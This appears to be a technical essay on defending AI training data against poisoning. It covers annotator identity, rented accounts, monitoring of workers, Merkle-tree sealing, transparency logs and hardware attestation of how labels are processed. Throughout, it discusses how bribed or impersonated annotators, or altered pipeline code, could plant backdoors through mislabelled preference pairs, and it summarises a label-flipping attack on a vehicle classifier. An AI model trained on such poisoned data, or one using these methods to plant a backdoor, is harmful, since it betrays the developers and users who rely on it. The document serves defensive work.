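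The comparison is somewhat too favourable to TAIBOM. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge in the text that SPDX allows checksums and that CycloneDX supports checks with hashes, so the unqualified judgement in their table goes too far. They also describe SPDX datasets as generic files or packages, which does not fit the dataset profile in SPDX 3.0. They call a hash check poisoning detection, but the bribed annotator's pair would pass it. They do say that "trusted" need not mean "secure", and they leave open how finely to describe parts of a dataset, which is the main problem for annotation.

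| Format | Finest detail | What is missing for annotation work |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance 1.0.0; OASIS draft 1.0 | Whole dataset; columns under the OASIS charter | History of individual pairs |
| Croissant 1.1 | Individual record | Agreed terms for first labels, reviews and instruction versions |
| SPDX 3.0 dataset profile | Dataset or file | Who judged or changed which pair |
| CycloneDX | Dataset as a component | The people, and the order of revisions |
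| C2PA 2.2 | Individual file, with a signature | Fields for judgements and reviews |
| TAIBOM | Dataset, with a signature and links to models | History inside the dataset |

A vendor starting today could reasonably write the history of each pair in Croissant and sign the resulting file by other means.

### Who signs the record

Someone has to vouch for the entries in the record, and the choice of who does so determines whom a buyer can blame. A delivery of 100,000 pairs, for example, might come from 400 annotators who each judge 250 pairs in ten sessions of 25.

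The simplest arrangement is for the vendor to sign the whole delivery once. The vendor manages only one key, and the annotators' work doesn't change. If a pair turns out to be poisoned, the signature ties the vendor to the delivery, which may be enough for a refund. But the buyer has only the vendor's word that A-7731 judged the pair. A corrupt project manager could change both the label and the pseudonym before the vendor signs, and an honest annotator would have no way to prove their innocence.

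If every annotator signs every judgement, the delivery contains 100,000 signatures. At 64 bytes each, a common size, they add up to 6.4 megabytes, and computing them takes very little time. The manager can no longer change A-7731's label without invalidating its signature, and A-7731 can't easily deny having chosen that label. Reviewers have to sign their changes too, or the manager could pass off tampering as a reviewer's correction.

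Managing 400 keys is the expensive part, because people lose laptops, forget passwords and leave. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Hugging Face lets developers sign the models they upload, but few do, probably because managing the keys is laborious and easy to get wrong. Freelance annotators, who may stay for only a few weeks, are unlikely to do better than software developers. They may also have good reason to dislike a permanent key that links all their judgments.

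Signing by session is a compromise. The annotator logs in and passes an identity check, and their computer creates a temporary key, uses it to sign the session's 25 judgements, and then deletes it. The delivery contains 4,000 signatures, nobody has to store a key overnight, and a thief who steals a key can forge judgements for only one session. If the vendor later finds that a stranger was using the account one morning, the buyer can discard the 25 pairs judged in that session and keep the annotator's other 225, provided it trusts the identity checks for those sessions.

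Session keys are probably the best choice for most purchases, but their reliability depends on who confirms the login. If the vendor's own server certifies each temporary key, the vendor can invent sessions as easily as it could invent annotators. An outside identity company could certify the keys instead. The vendor would then need that company's help to fake a session, or a real person's face and documents, which it can pay someone to provide.

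### Rented accounts

An annotator can pass every check and then let someone else do the work. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers. Pay on Outlier depends on the country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth more than one registered in India. A person with the right passport registers and someone abroad does the tasks, usually for a share of the pay. The reporters advertised for workers, offering 40% of an account's earnings, and one applicant replied that the owner of a Canadian account already paid 50%.

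One reporter posed as a Spanish resident and met a dealer called Felix, who had a Kenyan phone number. Felix began opening an Outlier account with the reporter's phone number, connecting through a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through a home internet connection. Platforms recognise and block the addresses of commercial VPN services, but traffic from a residential proxy in Spain looks like it comes from a Spanish household. Outlier sent a code to the reporter's phone and asked for photo ID, and the reporter stopped there.

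It is hard to tell how common this is. Felix boasted of ten working accounts a day, and the group had about 1,000 members, but dealers exaggerate. Another dealer, Rehan, took $100 for an account, demanded $50 more and never delivered. AlgorithmWatch gives no overall rate. It asked Outlier whether the company could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the tasks, and Outlier answered only that it checks every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts. Workers told the reporters that bans had become more frequent.

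A rented account makes the annotator field false even when every signature is valid. If one manager controls several accounts, they can also defeat majority voting among three annotators. A man calling himself Mugo, who offered workers for mathematics, physics and chemistry, told the reporters that he ran a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If one manager controlled 40 of the 1,000 accounts in a large pool and the vendor assigned three accounts to each pair at random, the manager would have a majority on about 0.5% of pairs. But expert work goes to small pools, and a manager with 40 of 100 chemistry accounts would have a majority on 35% of pairs.

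Most people who rent accounts want the wages and have no interest in planting a backdoor. But account rental makes planting one easier, because an attacker can pay for access to annotation tasks without passing an interview.

### Pasted answers and missing records

An annotator may also take on the work personally but have a chatbot write it. Mercor prohibits undisclosed use of AI for substantive content and can cut pay or remove people from projects for it, but publishes no figures on how often this happens.

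Research on cheaper crowd work suggests that workers' use of language models can be very common. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, put the rate at around 30% when workers had no instructions about models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

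These figures may not apply to a lawyer earning a professional rate in 2026, who has more to lose from being caught. But models have improved greatly since 2023, which makes them more tempting to use and their output harder to recognise. Both studies looked at written summaries. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on its choice leaves no prose to classify, so chatbot use could be higher for preference pairs without anyone noticing.

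Whether an annotator's use of a model does harm depends on what the buyer ordered. Buyers usually welcome a model that checks spelling. But a buyer who wants human preferences and receives a chatbot's will train its own model on them, along with any backdoor they carry. The record therefore needs to include the name and version of any approved model the annotator used, what they used it for, and the label or text before and after. If the instructions forbid all assistance, annotators who use a model anyway have a strong reason not to declare it.

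A subcontractor that returns only a finished file may have no session times, first labels or list of reviewers, so the vendor can record little more than the firm's name, the file's hash and the delivery date. No reliable figure exists for how often this happens. The vendor should mark the missing fields "unknown" for each affected pair, so the buyer can count those pairs and pay less for them if it chooses. A contract, or in some cases the law, can require better records.

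### Monitoring software as evidence

Vendors try to catch these problems by watching people work. Mercor uses a program called Insightful to check that the person it hired produced the work. Insightful measures working time, takes a few screenshots an hour and collects other signs of activity. Since 17 July 2026, Mercor has also blocked logins through VPNs and proxies and required a normal home or mobile connection. This should stop careless account renters but may do little against residential proxies.

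A screenshot doesn't show who is using the computer or what they do on a second device. Six screenshots an hour would also miss most short tasks, capturing a 40-second judgement about one time in 15. According to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026), Outlier's terms from August 2026 provide for a screenshot about once a minute on selected projects, and sometimes for video. At one a minute, the chance of capturing a 40-second judgement rises to two in three.

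Face checks give better evidence of identity. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* allows the company and its contractor Persona to check contributors' faces and identity documents when they sign up and at regular intervals. A passed check shows that the account's owner was available at that moment. An owner who receives half the earnings may willingly show their face whenever the platform asks and leave the annotation to another worker. Frequent, unannounced checks make this arrangement inconvenient, but workers object to them.

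On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb says Scale's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026). DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire session. The complaints also describe Outlier's face checks as invasive, repeated without explanation and contrary to European rules on biometric data. Four workers had asked Outlier for copies of their data, but none had received an answer. noyb also alleges that trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook receive workers'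 contact details and internet addresses, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*.

Scale AI rejected the claims the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it told workers about its practices and obtained their consent, and that it uses standard tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. A separate tool records the screen on certain projects, and contributors choose to switch it on before they start. Scale AI also says it does not sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

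The two sides are partly talking about different things. Centrum.cz points out that the optional screen recorder is separate from the trackers in the complaints, so consent to one does not settle the dispute over the other. A promise not to sell data also does not rule out sending it to Facebook for another purpose. But the transfers alone do not prove that anyone used the data for advertising, and regulators still have to decide what was lawful.

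A buyer has an interest in both sides of this argument. Veselovsky and colleagues showed that keystrokes are useful evidence, and someone who steadily types and revises an answer probably didn't paste it. But an advertising tracker doesn't help establish who judged a houseplant pair. Pressure to work fast can also undermine what the monitoring is meant to protect. DiPLab's Thomas Le Bonniec, citing interviews with workers, said that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for 200 tasks in 24 hours. At 40 seconds each, 200 judgements would take a little over two hours, which is manageable. But a worker writing 200 demonstrations would have to finish one every seven minutes without sleep, which makes it tempting to use a chatbot or have a cousin do some of the work.

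Monitoring data can also help an attacker. Researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley signed up as an employer, installed nine common monitoring programs, including Hubstaff and Time Doctor 2, and logged in as a worker to see what the programs sent out. Fortune (2026) reported that all nine passed names, email addresses or other identifying details to outside companies. Insightful was not among the programs that Fortune named. Someone who wants to bribe an annotator first has to find one, and a leaked list of people who work on a vendor's platform would help.

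A vendor can reduce that risk by keeping screenshots and face videos out of the custody record. The buyer needs the time and result of each check, and perhaps the right to have an auditor examine the raw material for a sample of sessions. How long the vendor keeps that material also matters. Centrum.cz reports that Outlier's privacy policy allows it to hold identity data for up to two years after a person last uses the service, or longer if the law requires. If a buyer discovers a backdoor in the third year, nobody may be able to match the pseudonym A-7731 to a person.

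## Sealing a delivery with hashes, signatures and public logs

A custody record is useful only if nobody can quietly edit it afterwards. Suppose an employee at the vendor changes the final label on pair 0048213 from A back to B and deletes the reviewer's correction. The record still looks complete and matches the label. Sealing the delivery exposes such edits if they are made after the seal. The vendor computes a single value from every label and record, signs it, has an outsider date it and enters it in a public log. The buyer recomputes the value when the delivery arrives and again whenever it trains on the data. Software companies routinely use each of these steps, but no annotation vendor appears to have announced that it seals deliveries this way.

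### From 200,000 pairs to one value

The vendor first specifies exactly how each record is written as bytes. A hash depends on every byte, so two programs that save the same record with different spacing or field order will produce different hashes, which causes a false alarm. Canonical versions of JSON, a common text format, and CBOR, a compact binary one, prevent this by allowing only one way to write each record. The vendor also has to settle details such as whether "é" is stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent.

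Next the vendor hashes each pair together with its label and its custody record. A suitable formula is

L = H(0 ∥ s ∥ id ∥ H(text) ∥ y ∥ H(record)),

where H is SHA-256 and ∥ means joining the bytes end to end. The text is the prompt and both answers, y is the final label, and s is a random number called a salt. The fields need fixed lengths. Otherwise the salt 501 with pair 23 would give the same bytes as the salt 50 with pair 123.

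The vendor then makes the hashes of the individual pairs the leaves of a Merkle tree, whose single top value, the root, commits to every item beneath it. The vendor joins neighbouring leaves and hashes them, N = H(1 ∥ left ∥ right), and repeats this with the results until only the root remains. The marker bytes, 0 for leaves and 1 for joined hashes, stop anyone from passing off two joined hashes as an item. The tree also fixes the number and order of the pairs, which separate seals on each pair would not.

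As a toy example with two-digit hashes, suppose four pairs have the leaves 17, 42, 58 and 63, and we join two values by keeping the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right.

- The first two leaves give 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, so 45.
- The last two give 3 × 58 + 7 × 63 = 615, so 15.
- The root is 3 × 45 + 7 × 15 = 240, so 40.

If someone changes the label on the third pair, its leaf might change from 58 to 71. The value above it then becomes 54 and the root becomes 13, so a buyer who holds the signed root 40 knows something has changed. The toy rule isn't secure, because anyone could find other leaves that lead to 40, but nobody has published a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

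Unlike a single hash of the whole file, a hash tree also lets the buyer find an altered pair by comparing its own leaf hashes with the vendor's list. The list for 200,000 pairs takes up 6.4 megabytes.

### Proving that one pair belongs to the delivery

The vendor can also prove that one pair was in the delivery without showing the others. For the third pair in the toy tree, the proof consists of the neighbouring leaf, 63, and the value from the other half, 45. The verifier hashes the pair to get 58, joins it with 63 to get 15, joins 45 with 15 to get 40, and compares 40 with the signed root.

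The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. Seventeen levels hold up to 131,072 leaves and eighteen hold up to 262,144, so the proof for one pair among 200,000 needs 18 hashes, or 576 bytes at 32 bytes each. Pairs at the very end of the list need slightly fewer hashes. An annotator could use such a proof to check that the delivery contains the label they chose, and a vendor could use one to show an auditor a single disputed pair.

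The salt serves the same purpose as the random number in a commitment. Each proof reveals a neighbouring leaf, and without a salt, a verifier who already knew that pair's text and record could guess its short label. Sixteen random bytes are enough. Every pair needs its own salt because the vendor must reveal the salt of any pair it opens. The buyer receives all the salts with the data, which adds 3.2 megabytes, but they are kept out of the public log.

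### Signing, dating and logging the root

The vendor signs a short statement containing the root, the number of pairs, the version of the byte format, the order number and a serial number for the delivery. The order number stops the vendor from reusing an old seal for another customer. A gap in the serial numbers reveals a missing delivery.

A signature doesn't prove when the vendor made it. Stokes, England and Kane point out in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* that the date comes from the signer's own clock, which a dishonest signer can set to any time. The vendor therefore sends a hash of the signed statement to a timestamp authority, an outside service that adds the time and signs the hash and time together.

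The last step is to enter the statement in a transparency log, a public list to which entries can be added but not removed or changed without detection. The log is a Merkle tree too, but its leaves are statements from many signers. Its operator returns a receipt, which contains a proof that the statement is in the log and the operator's signature on the log's root. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard format for receipts and a way to check them offline. The buyer uses the proof to compute the log's root from the statement, then checks the operator's signature on that root.

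The log receives only a hash of the data, so it doesn't expose any labels, but it can still reveal business secrets. A rival could count a vendor's deliveries and note their dates, and a carelessly chosen order number might identify the customer. A vendor whose customers want confidentiality could use a private log that outside auditors can read, but the public could then no longer check it.

When the delivery arrives, the buyer rebuilds the tree from the files, compares the root with the one in the signed statement, and checks the signature, timestamp and receipt. If each pair is five kilobytes, the whole delivery is one gigabyte, which a laptop can hash in seconds. The buyer should repeat the check each time it loads the data, because the files may sit in storage for months. The NSA guidance recommends a similar check before every training run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and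 auditing the database.

The vendor's root stops matching as soon as the buyer filters the data, so the buyer has to seal its own version and link it to the original. If the filter was only supposed to remove pairs, checking it only requires confirming that every remaining leaf appears in the vendor's list. Altering a pair's label would produce a leaf that is not in that list.

### Tools for signing and logging

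Sigstore, a free service for signing software, manages both the keys and the log. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties that identity to a temporary key that expires shortly after use, much like an annotator's session key. Sigstore's log, Rekor, then records the signature. Sigstore reports that the software package distributors Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central adopted its signed statements between May 2024 and January 2025, and that NVIDIA's catalogue adopted model signing in July 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, another of the company's projects uses the newest version of the log by default.

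Publishers don't always use these tools, however. PyPI had supported these signatures for 16 months when attackers published the malicious versions of LiteLLM, but LiteLLM's team began work on signing its releases only after the attack.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announced the new log's general release, says that Sigstore will periodically freeze the current log and open another, and that the log doesn't store full statements. A buyer who wants to be able to check a seal years later should therefore keep the statement and its proof with the data.

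The statement usually uses in-toto, an open format that ties claims to the hash of the thing they describe. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose using in-toto statements, signed through Sigstore, to record which version of a dataset went into a model. An automatic gate would check the evidence before admitting a dataset or model to training, and would quarantine anything with too little evidence. They have planned an evaluation but not reported one.

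The AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, promotes signing finished models. Signing can also protect data files, but one signature over a whole file doesn't let the buyer check individual pairs. In 2024 Google was still undecided about how much of a dataset to record, and Chaudhuri and colleagues described two extremes. A developer could record only the dataset's address, or could build a structure covering every record so that someone could later check whether a particular example had been used in training. A Merkle tree over individual pairs is an example of the second option.

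The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a more general design called SCITT. In Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a logging service checks each signed statement against a published policy, adds it to the log and issues a receipt. For annotation deliveries, the policy could require a pair count and a serial number. A vendor can also register one statement with several services to avoid depending on a single operator. The standard was written for software but allows other uses. The IETF published it in June 2026 along with the format for receipts. The companion standard for how programs communicate with these services was still with the editors late that month, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

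### Designs for training data

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) applies most of this procedure to labelled data. It first demonstrates an attack on a model that identifies vehicles from street recordings. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars in a dataset of about 9,600 clips. The trained model then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up less than 3% of the clips, so these errors could barely lower overall accuracy. But the 48 clips were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, so the attack is less subtle than it sounds. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, because Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks in another run but says that only roughly 182 were available for training.

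Dahme's defence requires each stage of the work to sign its output before the next stage uses it. Each clip has a leaf in a hash tree, and the leaf is a hash of the clip's identifier, its label, the recording's hash and the hash of the features computed from the recording. The training program rebuilds the tree before loading any data and aborts if the root doesn't match.

This would detect any truck labels changed after the sealing. But Dahme counts a compromised annotation vendor among the possible attackers, and builds the tree only after the labels arrive. If the vendor had already relabelled the 48 trucks, the seal would protect the wrong labels. The earlier signatures wouldn't help either, since the vendor would sign its own altered file.

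The formula also has no salt, but it was not meant to provide secrecy, and the dataset is public. If the labels were secret, someone with the leaves and all the other files could recover each label by trying all six vehicle types, which would take about 58,000 hashes in total.

In 2021 Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft proposed sealing training data with VAMP, an adaptation of a system for authenticating photographs and video. The creator of a dataset would sign a manifest, a list of hashes and descriptions, and a shared ledger would record it. Manifests could point to earlier ones, so that a developer could trace a model back to its datasets. VAMP could also check the small batches of data that models train on, but it needed a separate set of hashes for each batch size a developer might use. If every pair has its own hash, a program can check a batch of any size. Stokes and colleagues built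 VAMP as a web service but reported no experiments with poisoned data.

*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, to record deliveries of data sold in regular instalments. The provider registers the hash of each delivery, and both the provider and the buyer sign the record. The buyer then can't deny having received that exact file, and the provider can't claim to have sent a different one. An annotation vendor could usefully adopt these signed records even without a blockchain.

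The rest of Attestream mainly protects the seller. The buyer has to register each model it trains on the data, and the system suspends deliveries if the buyer misses a deadline. AI developers would probably refuse to publish even the timing of their training runs. Buyers could also cheat easily, since the system can't verify that a registered hash belongs to a real model.

Attestream also gives each buyer a slightly different copy so that the provider can trace leaks. In documents, it swaps synonyms and similar details. This traces leaks well but works badly for preference pairs, because the annotator judged the original wording and their signature doesn't match the altered text. Two buyers of the same dataset also can't compare roots to check that they received the same data.

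### Blockchain or ordinary log

A blockchain's main advantage is that no single company controls the log. The operator of an ordinary log could secretly keep two versions, which is much harder when thousands of computers have to agree on one. But a blockchain doesn't show whether a label was honest or stop a thief who has a valid key.

Oda calculates that the four records covering one delivery and its use would cost about $13 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $0.13 on a rollup, a cheaper network built on top of it. These figures assume particular currency and network prices, which fluctuate, but even $13 is trivial next to the price of 200,000 expert judgements. The stronger objections are that a public blockchain permanently exposes the pattern of a vendor's business and that the vendor has to guard another set of keys.

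An ordinary log is probably the better choice for a vendor with a few dozen customers, especially if outsiders check it. The vendor can get some of a blockchain's protection by publishing the log's root hash on one once a day. If each publication costs about $2.11, as Attestream's simplest record does on Ethereum, the total is about $770 a year, however many deliveries the log covers. Oda also allows for a version without a blockchain at its core, in which an audited database holds the signed records and the operator can periodically publish their hashes.

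### How seals fail

An intruder who steals the vendor's signing key can alter a delivery, rebuild the tree and sign the new root, and the buyer's signature check will pass. Temporary keys reduce this risk, but someone who steals a login to the signing service can get a new one. A vendor can keep a permanent key in a hardware device that never releases it, though an intruder inside the network may still be able to use the device to sign data. The vendor can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve each seal from a separate system.

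A log can expose such a forgery but can't prevent it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that the owner of a signing identity can watch the log and receive an alert when an unexpected entry appears. This works only if buyers reject seals without a receipt, as Birkholz and colleagues advise, because otherwise the thief can skip the log. The vendor also needs time to report a seal it didn't make, so it helps if the buyer waits a day between receiving a delivery and training on it.

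Timestamps from an outside authority limit the damage that a stolen signing key does to trust in older deliveries. If a thief copied the key on 24 March, the buyer can still trust a seal that the authority dated 10 March. Without an outside timestamp, the thief could backdate a forgery, so the buyer would have to doubt every seal made with that key.

A dishonest log operator could show the buyer a list that includes a forged seal and show the vendor a list that doesn't. Both lists would look valid, so the vendor's monitoring would find nothing. Logs offer consistency proofs, which show that an older list is the unchanged beginning of a newer one. In an example from Steele and colleagues, six hashes link a log of 20 entries to the same log at 104 entries. These proofs catch an operator who rewrites a list that someone has already seen, but not one who keeps two separate lists. To catch that,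 readers have to compare the roots they were shown or rely on witnesses, independent parties who check each new root and add their own signatures. Sigstore promised built-in witnessing in *Rekor v2*, its announcement of the test version, but the feature was not yet available at the general release.

A vendor that sells one dataset to several customers can send each a different version with its own valid seal. The customers can discover this by comparing roots, if they know about each other. A public list with one root for each product version makes the comparison easier.

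A more basic problem is sealing too late. If annotators work for six weeks and the vendor seals the delivery at the end, an intruder has up to six weeks to change a label undetected. Sealing new judgements every hour cuts this to an hour at most and takes 24 signatures a day. A reviewer's correction then becomes a new entry that refers to the first label, instead of overwriting it. If an annotation vendor had done this during a breach like Mercor's, its customers could also have checked most of that week's judgements, provided the intruder hadn't obtained the signing key or got into the labelling tool. Hourly seals don't protect against an annotator who deliberately enters false labels.

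Seals also fail when nobody checks them or the check is inadequate. A training script may print a warning about a mismatch and continue. It may also accept any valid signature, including one an attacker made with their own key, so it must verify that the signer is the vendor. The expected root also needs protection, because anyone who can replace the data can probably replace an unsigned root stored in the same folder. An engineer who can edit the script can delete the check, so somebody else should have to approve changes to it.

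### Choosing signatures that will last

A buyer may need to check a seal ten years after the purchase, and some signature schemes may not stay secure that long. A large enough quantum computer could forge signatures in the two most common modern schemes, ECDSA and Ed25519. The NSA guidance therefore recommends that developers adopt quantum-resistant signatures for datasets, including data for fine-tuning and for learning from human feedback. Dahme uses ML-DSA-65, a quantum-resistant scheme that has been a US standard since 2024, and keeps SHA-256 for the tree because known quantum attacks don't weaken it enough to matter.

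ML-DSA's security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The known quantum attack on ECDSA and Ed25519 doesn't solve these problems, so a vendor choosing a scheme today should use ML-DSA or another quantum-resistant standard. For long-lived data, the vendor could add a second signature from a scheme that relies only on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both.

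ML-DSA-65 signatures are much larger, at 3,309 bytes each compared with 64 for Ed25519. The extra size doesn't matter for one signature on a root. But if annotators signed each of 100,000 judgements separately, the signatures would take up about 331 megabytes instead of 6.4. Signing 4,000 sessions would take only about 13 megabytes, which is another reason to prefer signing by session. Software support may be the bigger obstacle. The IETF's formats for statements and receipts can carry newer signatures, but their published examples still use an older elliptic-curve scheme.

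### Renewing old seals

A seal can outlast the schemes that protect it if it is renewed before they are broken. To renew a seal, the buyer or vendor collects the original statement, signature, timestamp and receipt, hashes them together, signs the result with a newer scheme, and has it timestamped and logged again. Suppose a vendor seals a delivery with ECDSA in 2026, the buyer renews the seal in 2027, and someone learns to forge ECDSA signatures in 2031. The renewal still proves that the original signature existed in 2027, when nobody could have forged it.

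Buyers have to renew a seal before anyone can forge the old signatures, and nobody knows when that will become possible. The first person who learns to forge them may keep quiet about it. Buyers with important data under ECDSA or Ed25519 signatures should probably renew early instead of waiting for news of a forgery.

A weak hash function takes more work to replace. If someone can make two files with the same hash, a dishonest vendor could prepare a clean file and a poisoned one that both match the original root. Signing that root again with a stronger scheme wouldn't help, because the root would still match both files. The buyer has to rebuild the tree from the data with a stronger hash function before such pairs of files become practical to make.

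SCITT supports part of this. A logging service can issue a fresh receipt for an old statement with a new key or algorithm, and the vendor or buyer can register the statement with a second service. A fresh receipt renews only the log operator's signature, so the vendor's signature still needs the procedure above. The buyer can carry out that procedure alone, even if the vendor has gone out of business, as long as it has kept the data and the complete seal.

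## Proving that the data was processed as described

A seal protects only the finished delivery. By then, the vendor's software has merged the judgements of several annotators, dropped the pairs that failed review and exported the rest. A mistake or a malicious line of code in any of these steps can change a label. The vendor therefore also needs to show that the delivery is f(D), where D is the raw annotations and f is the program the two sides agreed on.

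Suppose three annotators judge the dark-hallway pair in which answer A recommends an aspidistra and answer B recommends lavender. Two choose A and one chooses B, so a majority vote should return A. But if an engineer has added a line that reverses the label whenever the prompt contains "dark", the program returns B and the vendor seals the wrong label.

### Running the program again

The simplest check is for the buyer to run the program. The vendor hands over the raw annotations and the program, and the buyer compares the Merkle root of its own output with that of the delivered data. For 200,000 pairs with three labels each, this should take seconds on a laptop, and the buyer doesn't have to trust anyone's hardware. The program must produce the same bytes every time, so the vendor has to fix the library versions, the order of the records and any random seeds. Tan and colleagues recommend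 recording similar details for training runs.

A vendor may have good reasons to keep the raw annotations private. The annotations show which annotators usually agree with the majority, which a buyer could use to decide whom to hire away. They may also include rejected work or the scores the vendor uses to catch fraud. An outside auditor could run the program under a confidentiality agreement, but then the buyer has to trust the auditor.

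To prove a majority vote, the vendor can instead commit to all the raw data and then reveal only a small part of it. The buyer picks pairs at random from the committed list, and the vendor reveals their labels with proofs that they belong to the list. If somebody reversed 250 of 200,000 labels, a check of 1,000 pairs has a 71% chance of including at least one of them, and a check of 3,700 has a 99% chance. A single mismatch between the labels and the reported majority is conclusive, because the same three votes always give the same result, even when annotators honestly disagree. Spot checks work badly for steps that compare pairs with each other, such as removing near-duplicates, because the buyer would need to see the other pairs too.

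### A signed report from the processor

A trusted execution environment lets the vendor keep the raw data secret and still prove which program processed it. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine this way, so the vendor can run ordinary software inside it.

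Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, set out a protocol for Intel's version, TDX. Applied to the majority vote, it would work like this:

1. The buyer reviews the program's source code, builds the virtual machine that contains it and notes the hash of the result, h_f. The buyer also sends the vendor a fresh random number, n.
2. The vendor starts the virtual machine. Intel's trusted module hashes its contents before it runs. This hash is called the measurement.
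3. The program loads the raw annotations into protected memory and hashes them, which gives h_in. It counts the votes, writes the delivery and hashes that too, which gives h_out.
4. The processor puts the measurement, n, h_in and h_out into a report and adds a checksum that depends on a secret key inside the hardware.
5. A separate protected program from Intel verifies the checksum and signs the report with a certified key.
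6. The buyer checks the signature against Intel's public key, and then checks the contents. The measurement must equal h_f, n must be the number that the buyer sent, h_in must match the sealed raw annotations, and h_out must match the file that arrived.

The engineer's extra line changes the measurement, so the buyer rejects the delivery. If someone replaces the file after the export, the new file won't match h_out. The random number stops the vendor from reusing an old report.

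A matching measurement shows only that the approved program started, so the buyer still depends on whoever reviewed that program. The measurement may also leave out some files the program reads. Gramine, which runs ordinary software in Intel's older SGX environment, checks the contents of files listed as "trusted" but not those listed as "allowed". If a vendor put its filtering rules in an allowed file, an engineer could change them without changing the measurement.

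*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on an up-to-date list of approved measurements and on the chip maker's own signing system. If someone finds a flaw in version 2.0 of the export program, the buyer has to remove that version from the list, or the vendor can keep using it and still pass the check.

### Laminator, Atlas and later systems

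*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design for attesting claims about training data. A script inside an SGX environment measures a property of a dataset or model, and the processor signs the result. In one test, the script calculated the distribution of race and sex in two datasets. Hashing the data and producing the report added 36 milliseconds (0.36%) to a ten-second job on 2 megabytes of census records, and 1.14 seconds (2.05%) to a 54-second job on 100 megabytes of photographs. The overhead for training a model was at most 0.32%.

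Laminator's reports took roughly 17 to 32 milliseconds each, however much data they covered. That adds little to the time needed to process a whole dataset, but it added up to 3,955% when the smallest model made a single prediction, which took less than a millisecond. A vendor should therefore get one report for an entire export instead of one for each pair.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, covers a chain of several steps. It runs each step inside a TDX machine, which signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the environment. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. If a vendor was supposed to merge, filter and export its annotations in three such steps, the buyer could follow the chain back from the delivery and notice if the vendor had skipped the filter. Atlas keeps the records in an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor log.

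Atlas lengthened training by less than 8% in preliminary tests on fine-tuning two text models. Atlas assumes that whoever runs the log and keeps the list of expected hashes is honest. Spoczynski and colleagues imagine that model vendors or independent parties might do this job, but a buyer of annotations should insist on an independent party, since the buyer is trying to check the vendor.

PAL\*M extends the approach to large datasets and to graphics processors. Chantasantitam and colleagues preprocessed about 740,000 records of book text, and found that attestation added only one second to a job of just under four minutes if the whole dataset was in protected memory. If the program read the records from disk as it needed them, the job took 379 seconds instead of 236, or 60% longer. (The paper gives 38%, because it divides the extra time by the new total.)

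Reading from disk costs more because the machine's administrator controls the disk and could change a record after the program hashes it but before the program uses it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use, together with its position in the dataset, and multiplies the hashes:

M = h(d₁ ∥ 1) × h(d₂ ∥ 2) × … × h(dₙ ∥ n) mod q,

where q is a large prime. The program can read the records in any order and get the same M, but M changes if someone alters a record or moves it. A delivery of 200,000 text pairs easily fits in memory and avoids this cost. For a large collection of videos, the program could check each item against a Merkle tree as it reads it, which would probably be faster than multiplying numbers of 2,048 bits.

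The overheads for Laminator and PAL\*M don't include the overhead of the protected environment itself, because the jobs without attestation also ran inside one. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work that put this overhead below 10% for models such as Llama 2.

Laminator and PAL\*M also share a weakness, because they measure the program only as it starts. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that an attacker may take control of the program later through a flaw in a common machine-learning library or in the way the program loads files. An attacker who slipped a record designed to exploit such a flaw into the raw annotations could make the approved program export different labels, and the attestation report would look normal.

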